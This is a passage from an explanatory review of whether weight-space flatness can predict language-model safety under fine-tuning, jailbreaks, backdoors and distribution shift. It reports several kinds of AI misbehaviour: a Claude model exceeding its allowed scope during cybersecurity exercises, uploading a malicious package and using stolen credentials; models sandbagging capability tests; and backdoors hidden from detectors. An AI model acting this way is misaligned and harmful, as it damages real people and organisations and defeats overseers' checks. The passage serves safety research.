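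### New inputs inside a wide basin

The last column of the VISAGE table shows the effect of removing the system prompt, which changes the input but not the weights. Mistral's score falls from 82.0 to 64.9, below Vicuna's, and an earlier version of Mistral falls from 74.1 to 20.8. A basin therefore depends on the kind of input as well as the model, much as whether a gene deletion in yeast is neutral depends on the growth medium. A score measured with one system prompt can be badly wrong for a customer who writes a different one.

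Peng and colleagues also ran a harder test, using six prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat LLaMA2's refusals. Four of the prompts worked on the original model, but small random changes to the weights made the attacks much less successful. For these prompts, the original weights were less safe than some nearby weights, although they were well inside the basin for plain requests. This is probably because the attackers had tuned their prompts to the original weights. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before each answer as a simple defence, but they expect attackers could respond by tuning prompts against many noisy copies at once.

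Six prompts are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but one success inside a wide basin shows that tolerating weight noise is different from tolerating new inputs. Bach and colleagues found a similar difference with a method for restoring refusals after fine-tuning. The method raised the VISAGE score of a fine-tuned Qwen model from 21.1 to 56.1. On Llama-3.1 8B, it reduced the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 25.5% to 3.0%, but an attack that interferes with the beginning of the model's answer still succeeded against the restored model 63% of the time. They did not report a VISAGE score and results for this attack on the same model, so the comparison is indirect.

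### Harmful directions and random directions

VISAGE may also miss the changes in weights that matter most, because it uses only random directions. The path that fine-tuning takes is nearly perpendicular to almost any random direction, so Peng and colleagues plotted it along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

According to a theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the expected loss of safety from a small random step of length η in a model with n weights is η²/(2n) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose that a model has a billion weights and that safety depends on only ten directions, each with a curvature of 100. A random step of length 0.1 reduces safety by about 0.000000005 on average, while a step of the same length along one of the ten directions reduces it by 0.5, a hundred million times as much. An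 assessor would have to try an impractical number of random directions to find one that lies mostly within the sensitive ten. Random noise destroys refusals only when it is large enough to change everything else in the model too.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the basin along the alignment direction, which leads from a base model to its safety-trained version, and along directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the largest perturbation at which each model remained safe.

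| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along a harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues followed Peng's method for mapping the basin, so their distances should be roughly comparable with those above. Peng measured at intervals of about 0.05, more than three times the largest harmful-direction value. Measurements that far apart would probably show a broad basin along random directions and none along a harmful one.

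They also report that the harmful directions were closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction (89.96 degrees) than random ones were (89.51 degrees), and take this as evidence that the alignment direction encodes safety. But both are nearly perpendicular. The measured tolerances are much stronger evidence that the basin is narrow.

The training method AsFT penalises any change in the weights outside the alignment direction. In tests of the method, Llama-2 was fine-tuned to classify news stories, with up to 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT. Its accuracy on news stories was about the same with either method. Penalising changes along the alignment direction instead did not help. However, a penalty on everything outside one direction restrains nearly the whole update,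 so AsFT may work largely by keeping the weights close to where they started.

### Refusals after a hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning can move a model out of the basin even without harmful data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three versions each of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: as released, after extra training on 256 refusals, and after extra training on 10,000. The extra training brought the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests to 0%. They then fine-tuned every version on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content.

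The table gives attack success rates in per cent and includes two methods that might protect refusals. ASAM is an adaptive version of sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains towards flat minima. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, ordinary | 100, ASAM | 100, LoRA | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000, ASAM | 5,000, LoRA |
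|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 52.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

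In both model families, the version with 256 extra refusals had a perfect score before ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the released version after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The same happened with a second set of harmless examples. A test before fine-tuning would have favored the version that did worse afterward.

A flatness test might have done so too. Guo and colleagues measured curvature with the Fisher information, which reflects how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. They defined the sharpness of each part of the network as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information. Safety training made the model much flatter, lowering its sharpness for refusals to about a hundredth of the released model's across most of the network.

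After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness in the output part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold. The control was a model trained on science questions instead of refusals, then fine-tuned on the same kind of harmless examples. Its sharpness for science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same part of the network. If the last layer had shared the full hundredfold drop in sharpness during safety training, it would still be about nine times flatter after the 11-fold rise than in the released model, which refuses far more reliably. The level of curvature is therefore a poor guide to how safe a model is.

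Part of the hundredfold drop may also reflect greater confidence in refusing. The measure uses the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. In the two-score example above, this gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the squared gradient a hundredfold, while the true curvature, p(1 − p), falls only about ninefold. A loss of confidence after fine-tuning could also raise the measure, but it would tend to do so in every layer, and the measure fell in the middle layers. The shift of sharpness towards the output is therefore better supported than the size of the overall drop.

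### Whether fine-tuning erases refusals or overrides them

Guo and colleagues propose that a model's earlier layers detect harmful requests and its last layers turn this detection into a refusal. On this account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the last step but leaves the detection intact. When they decoded the intermediate layers after fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for complying grew faster.

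They also copied the last layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost no computation remains after the last layer, so copying its activations replaces nearly everything the fine-tuned model computed.

Recovery experiments are more convincing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. Such small corrections would probably not work if the model had lost the ability to recognise a harmful request.

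An older explanation is that the damage comes from a few unusual training examples that conflict with refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least. The attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every version of Llama, so conflicting examples worsen the damage but are not necessary for it.

General ability also declined. The released Llama model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give about 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Refusal was more fragile than other abilities in the 100-example runs, but the longer runs damaged the model's abilities across the board. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests were mainly in English.

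### Limits of flatness-seeking fine-tuning

ASAM reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples in all six versions, which is some evidence that flatter fine-tuning helps. But attack success rates for Llama were still 42% to 78%. With 5,000 examples, the rates under ASAM were 34% to 69% across both families, and the released Qwen model did slightly worse with ASAM than with ordinary fine-tuning.

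LoRA protected refusals better than ASAM in every comparison, although it is not designed to find flat minima. Restricting how the weights can change thus seems to have mattered more than seeking flatness. However, the ASAM runs used batches half the size of those in ordinary fine-tuning and therefore took about twice as many steps, which may have put ASAM at a disadvantage. LoRA's protection also weakened with more data. In the released Llama model, the attack success rate with LoRA was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

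ASAM's success may be limited partly because it flattens the loss on the fine-tuning examples, which contain no refusals, so the loss on refusals can stay steep.

### The quartic law

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how harmless fine-tuning reaches the sensitive directions. It requires three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Safety depends on a small number of directions with high curvature.
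- At first, fine-tuning moves the weights almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

An example with two weights shows how this works. Safety depends only on y, and its loss is ½λy². The fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, and both weights start at zero. The slope along y is zero at first, so training moves only x, and an assessor who checked the first step would find no threat to safety. But as x grows, so does the pull on y. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ½ct², so the loss of safety is about

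½λ × (½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 1, the damage is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for networks in general, with c replaced by a measure of how strongly the training path bends towards the sensitive directions. This growth could explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly even though the underlying change is smooth. It also suggests that a defence that removes the harmful part of the first update will fail later, unless it keeps tracking the path.

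The law rests on strong assumptions. The model must start with exactly the ideal responses, although Springer and colleagues state that a weaker condition is enough. Training must follow the slope continuously in small steps, and the result applies only early in training. The law also requires the error in the calculated safety loss to be negligible. That error can grow with the cube of the distance moved, which is roughly proportional to t early in training, and t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

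The experiments support the first condition but do not test the law. In models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, Springer and colleagues found that the curvature for safe answers was concentrated in few directions. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, this measure generally separated harmful training sets from harmless ones, with one clear exception, but with LoRA it did not reliably predict harm. They did not measure how the path bends, which requires too much computation, or plot damage against training time.

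Their results also show that fine-tuning does not always damage safety in practice. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the larger model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on either conversation summaries or school mathematics.

The theory is compatible with the finding that safety training flattens the model, because both studies find that the curvature for safety is concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues found that the top direction in each part of the network held an average of 49% of the curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. A hundredfold drop in curvature also allows only a tenfold increase in displacement, as noted earlier, and fine-tuning can cancel that benefit by moving the weights further along those few directions.

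### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Weight noise can also be used to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random noise should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before damaging the ability it is hiding.

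Researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the models' weights, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. In their tests, this ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones. In most of the sandbagging cases, they had instructed or trained the model to underperform. In one case, Mistral Large underperformed after reading a note implying that a high score would prevent its deployment. Its accuracy on 30 mathematics problems was 67%, and two noisy versions scored 100%.

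Later tests were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which concealed abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The auditors classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after they could also train the models. The researchers tried weight noise only afterwards, when they knew the answers, and found it somewhat promising but saw no strong evidence that it would have let the auditors win. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a more targeted method with existing ones, including weight noise.

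A higher score after adding noise to the weights suggests that the original test understated the model's ability. It does not show that the model was underperforming on purpose, because Gan and Isola also saw gains from random weight changes in ordinary pretrained models.

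## What an evaluator can conclude about deployment

Once a developer releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed while its users, tools and tasks change. Flatness would help with the release decision only if it helped an evaluator predict how well the model would perform under those changes in a way that ordinary tests could not do more easily.

### How deployment differs from a test

Most safety tests give a model short tasks that an evaluator wrote in advance. In deployment, users send requests that nobody anticipated and connect the model to email accounts, code repositories and the open internet. They also leave it to work for hours, so an early mistake can affect every later step. A model may also act differently because it recognises a test, or because it mistakes real use for one.

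Anthropic documented mistakes of this kind in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from several points in the run with stronger signs that the network was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was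 unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The error therefore seems to have depended partly on that long history, which tests with short tasks leave out.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

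Measuring flatness does not fill the gap in the audits, because the evaluator needs inputs to compute the loss on and would naturally take them from the existing tests. If none of those tests combines mixed signals with an impossible task, the flatness score reflects how the model handles that combination only to the extent that this handling depends on the same weights as the tested behaviour.

### A weight that no test uses

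An invented network with two weights shows how completely a flatness measurement can miss a fault. Its output is

w₁ × relu(x₁) + w₂ × relu(x₂),

where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are never negative, the right output is always x₁, and x₂ happens to be 0 in every test. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3, the network gives the right answer to every test. But if a user sends the input (1, 1), it returns 1 − 3 = −2 where the right answer is 1.

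The curvature along w₂ is zero, as it is for the weights on the dark edge pixels described earlier, and every measure of sharpness gives this network the same score as a sound network with w₂ = 0. The measured loss is flat along weights that matter only for untested inputs, much as a mutation can be neutral in one environment and harmful in another.

Suppose the evaluator now adds the missing kind of input, so that x₂ is 1 in one test out of 100. The faulty network is off by 3 on that test, which raises its average loss (half the squared error) from 0 to 0.045, while the sound network's loss stays at 0. The ordinary test error is therefore enough to detect the fault once the test set includes the right input. The curvature along w₂ rises to 0.01 in both networks, because the Hessian of this loss depends only on the inputs, so curvature still does not distinguish them.

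A weight like w₂ could be left over from earlier training on data that the tests do not cover, or someone could have put it there. But large networks reuse most of their weights for many kinds of input, so a fault on untested inputs may also affect the loss on tested ones. Research on hidden triggers gives some idea of how often this happens.

### Hidden triggers and sharpness

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, such as photographs with a small patch in one corner and a wrong label. The model then passes ordinary tests, because they do not contain the trigger.

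*BackdoorBench* (2024) measured the sharpness of backdoored image classifiers separately on clean images and on images with the trigger. Most of the classifiers were at relatively flat points for clean images, as one would expect from the example of the invented network. At least one was a clear exception. The classifier backdoored with the WaNet attack had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 176.2 on clean images. On images with the trigger, some classifiers were flatter than on clean ones and others much sharper.

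Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored classifiers had reached sharper minima than a clean one. They attribute this to having to learn two sets of data at once. The two results are compatible, since a minimum can be fairly flat and still sharper than a clean model's. But they computed curvature on training samples, and the training set in the attack they study contains poisoned images. An evaluator who has only clean images might see a smaller difference.

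Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) developed a measure meant to detect such faults from clean data in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They run a trained model through five or ten steps of sharpness-aware minimisation, each on a small random batch of training examples, and record how much the sharpness fluctuates. Small batches matter because the slopes of individual examples can cancel out when averaged over the full training set, as in Opazo's counterexample.

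In one test, a clean image classifier and one with a backdoor, from a training set in which 1% of the images were poisoned, were equally accurate on clean images. Ordinary adaptive sharpness was 1.7 times as high in the backdoored model, while directional sharpness was 16 times as high. Another test used a classifier trained on images in which a coloured square often indicated the label. Its directional sharpness was 12 times that of a normal classifier, although its ordinary sharpness was only 4% higher.

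These differences are large, but each comes from a single pair of models. Tan and colleagues also found a fivefold difference in directional sharpness between two clean classifiers, one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation and the other with a standard optimiser. A high score could therefore reflect a difference in training method rather than a fault, and they recommend setting the threshold separately for each family of tasks. They acknowledge that a trigger can lie outside the data distribution, and that some faults may be impossible to detect from the model and its training data. In the invented network, directional sharpness would miss the fault if x₂ were 0 in the training data too, because the loss would have no slope along w₂ for any example.

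Weights can contain evidence of a backdoor, and this evidence can be unrelated to flatness. An evaluator who read the weights of the invented network would see the −3. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted by confining the changes to parts of the model that the statistic did not scan and filling the scanned parts with misleading values, the statistic failed in all 16 cases. Any flatness test that developers or attackers know about could fail for the same reason.

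### In-distribution accuracy and agreement between models

The simplest alternative to flatness as a predictor of accuracy on shifted data is accuracy on ordinary test data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the two accuracies were strongly correlated for many models and shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

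An evaluator who has inputs from the new setting but no correct answers for them can also check how often different models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy on familiar and shifted data follows a straight line across models, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 80% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. Both pairs fit the line "shifted = 2 × familiar − 100", so a model with 85% accuracy on familiar inputs should have about 70% on shifted ones. In practice, researchers rescale the percentages before fitting the line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

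Agreement between models is a poor guide to accuracy when they all rely on the same shortcut, because they then agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that the method would systematically overestimate performance in this case.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten predictors, including agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. None measures flatness, and all need unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual performance for two of the better predictors. The confidence method finds a cut-off on familiar data and predicts accuracy from the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds it.

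| Shifted data | Agreement | Confidence above a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Photographs from unusual viewpoints | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| Heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Photographs chosen because earlier models got them wrong | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | −0.637 | 0.296 |
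| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.530 | 0.052 |

Agreement was nearly perfect on mild shifts but ranked models in the wrong order on both medical collections. Unlike all ten methods, flatness has the advantage of needing no inputs from the new setting, so its closest alternative before deployment is in-distribution accuracy.

### When better test results mean worse performance

Higher in-distribution accuracy can also go with lower accuracy under distribution shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17. They used ten random seeds for each network and trained for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, the classifiers that did better on the hospitals seen in training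 tended to do worse on the new one.

The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained thousands of classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. As ordinary accuracy increased across these classifiers, accuracy on data from the new hospital first rose and then fell. An evaluator who chose the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy would have missed the most robust ones. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of the five other data sets.

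The inverse pattern occurs when a feature helps in one setting and misleads in another, as colour did in the digit experiment by Ramé and colleagues. Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier surveys overlooked such patterns. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten pretrained networks, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own data.

A second predictor would be most valuable in these cases. It is not yet known whether flatness can serve as one, but a study could test this with the classifiers that Teney and colleagues describe.

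### Direct tests on shifted inputs

An evaluator who can anticipate a shift can test it directly, for instance by translating harmful requests into other languages, but the result may reveal little about other shifts. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence implies another and tested them on seven other data sets for the same task. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for two models trained on the same data. Guessing gives 50%.

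| Model | Science questions (SciTail) | Sentences with reordered words (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 60.7 | 69.6 |

Each model would look more robust than the other on one of these tests. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether a model that did better on one shifted test than its ordinary accuracy predicted also did so on the others. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and its sign could change from one model to another. They recommend using several shifted tests.

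Even a test built to copy a known failure can differ from deployment. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real systems.

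### How to validate a flatness test

To show that flatness helps despite these alternatives, researchers would need to fix their main choices before seeing any results. An invented study might specify the following:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Refusing requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Shift | The same requests in ten languages that safety training did not cover |
| Failure | Complying with more than 5% of the translated requests |
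| Measure | Average rise in the loss on English refusals under random noise |
| Radius | Noise equal to 1% of the length of each layer's weights |

Without such a plan, a study can find a relationship by chance. Five measures, four radii and two ways of normalising the scores give 40 combinations. If flatness were unrelated to failure, about two would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers should also choose the cut-off between flat and sharp on some training recipes (combinations of data, optimiser, learning rate and other settings) and test it on others. The surveys of trained models found correlations that held within one recipe but reversed across several. A random split of the models could miss such a reversal because it would put near-copies in both halves. Near-copies also make a study look larger than it is. With ten recipes, ten models per recipe and a correlation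 of 0.8 between models from the same recipe, the standard formula for grouped samples gives 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), so the 100 models are equivalent to about 12 independent ones.

Several runs per recipe are still necessary because chance differences between runs can hide a real effect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks omitting the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

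An evaluator mainly needs to know whether flatness improves a prediction that already uses ordinary accuracy, agreement and direct tests. Boglioni and colleagues' method of removing the effect of ordinary accuracy suits this purpose. Suppose an evaluator predicts from the simpler measures that a model will comply with 8% of the translated requests, and it complies with 11%, leaving 3 percentage points unexplained. Flatness adds information if sharper models tend to have more unexplained compliance and this also holds for held-out recipes.

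Finally, the study should include models with deliberate faults. Tan and colleagues argue that a measure used for certification must still work when training has gone wrong, by accident or on purpose, and that correlations among honestly trained models are not enough. Some of the faulty models should come from a team that knows the flatness test and tries to pass it.

### Screening a hundred models

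Even a flatness test that passed such a study might not reduce risk by much. Suppose 10 out of 100 models would fail in deployment, and the test correctly classifies 65% of the failing models and 65% of the sound ones. On average, it clears 58.5 of the 90 sound models and 3.5 of the 10 failing ones. Of the 62 models it clears, 5.6% would fail, compared with 10% before screening.

The test nearly halves the failure rate among the models it clears, but it rejects 31.5 sound models while catching 6.5 failing ones. To lower that rate to 1%, it would have to classify about 92% of sound models and about 92% of failing models correctly.

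The benefit also depends on why models fail. If all ten have faults like the one in the invented network, they look as flat as sound models, and the test clears 65% of each group. If flatter models tend to be less robust, as they were among the CLIP models, the test could be right only 35% of the time.

| What the test does | Models cleared | Failing models among them | Failure rate among cleared models |
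|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 65% of each group right | 62 | 3.5 | 5.6% |
| Clears 65% of each group | 65 | 6.5 | 10% |
| Gets 35% of each group right | 38 | 6.5 | 17% |

Researchers need many failing models to know which row applies. With ten failing models, an estimated detection rate of 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 91 failing models, or roughly 910 models in total if one in ten fails. Only small models are cheap enough to train in such numbers, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

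A weak test is more useful for deciding which models to examine first. In the first row, the 38 models that the test does not clear include, on average, 6.5 of the 10 failing ones. An evaluator with time to examine only 38 models closely would find an average of 3.8 failing ones by choosing at random. The cleared models would still need their ordinary tests.

### Narrow claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the overall conclusion into smaller claims, some of which may concern changes to the weights. Flatness is best suited as evidence for the claims about weight changes, although Tan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had explored sharpness as a practical certificate of generalisation.

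The most natural example is tolerance of compression, in which an operator rounds the weights to save memory. If 4-bit rounding allows 16 evenly spaced values between −r and r, it changes a weight by up to r/15, or 6.7% of r. Rounding to 8 bits, with 256 values, changes it by up to 0.4% of r. The evaluator should therefore measure sharpness at a radius that matches the planned rounding.

Tan and colleagues compared two image classifiers before and after 4-bit rounding. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.4% in the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and from 91.8% to 89.3% in the one trained normally. This supports the claim that flatter minima are more robust to rounding, but only for accuracy and in one pair of models. For a safety case, the evaluator would need to measure flatness by the rise in the loss on refusals instead of the average loss, and then repeat the safety tests on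 the compressed model. If there is only one compressed version, those tests make the flatness measurement almost redundant. The measurement could save work if operators plan to use many versions and tests on a sample of them confirm its predictions.

A developer might also claim that refusals will survive any small change to the weights, such as a hardware error or a tightly limited update. Tests with random noise support this claim only for random errors. For an update, the evaluator needs to measure how much refusals can degrade in the worst case, because safety-trained models tolerate far smaller weight changes in harmful directions than in random ones. Evaluators usually search for the worst case by increasing the loss step by step, but this can miss the maximum and so underestimate the danger. A guarantee requires a proven upper bound on the loss within a given radius of the original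 weights. The developer also has to show that updates stay within that radius, which is difficult for customer fine-tuning, since a hundred harmless examples can be enough to undo refusals.

Outside evaluators often cannot see the training data, so they may have to trust the developer's measurement. Tan and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. They estimate that proving the directional sharpness score for VGG-11, an image classifier, would take 89 minutes, compared with more than 13 years for the whole training run. The proof covers only the calculation, so a safety case would still need evidence from a validation study that the score predicts the behaviour in question.
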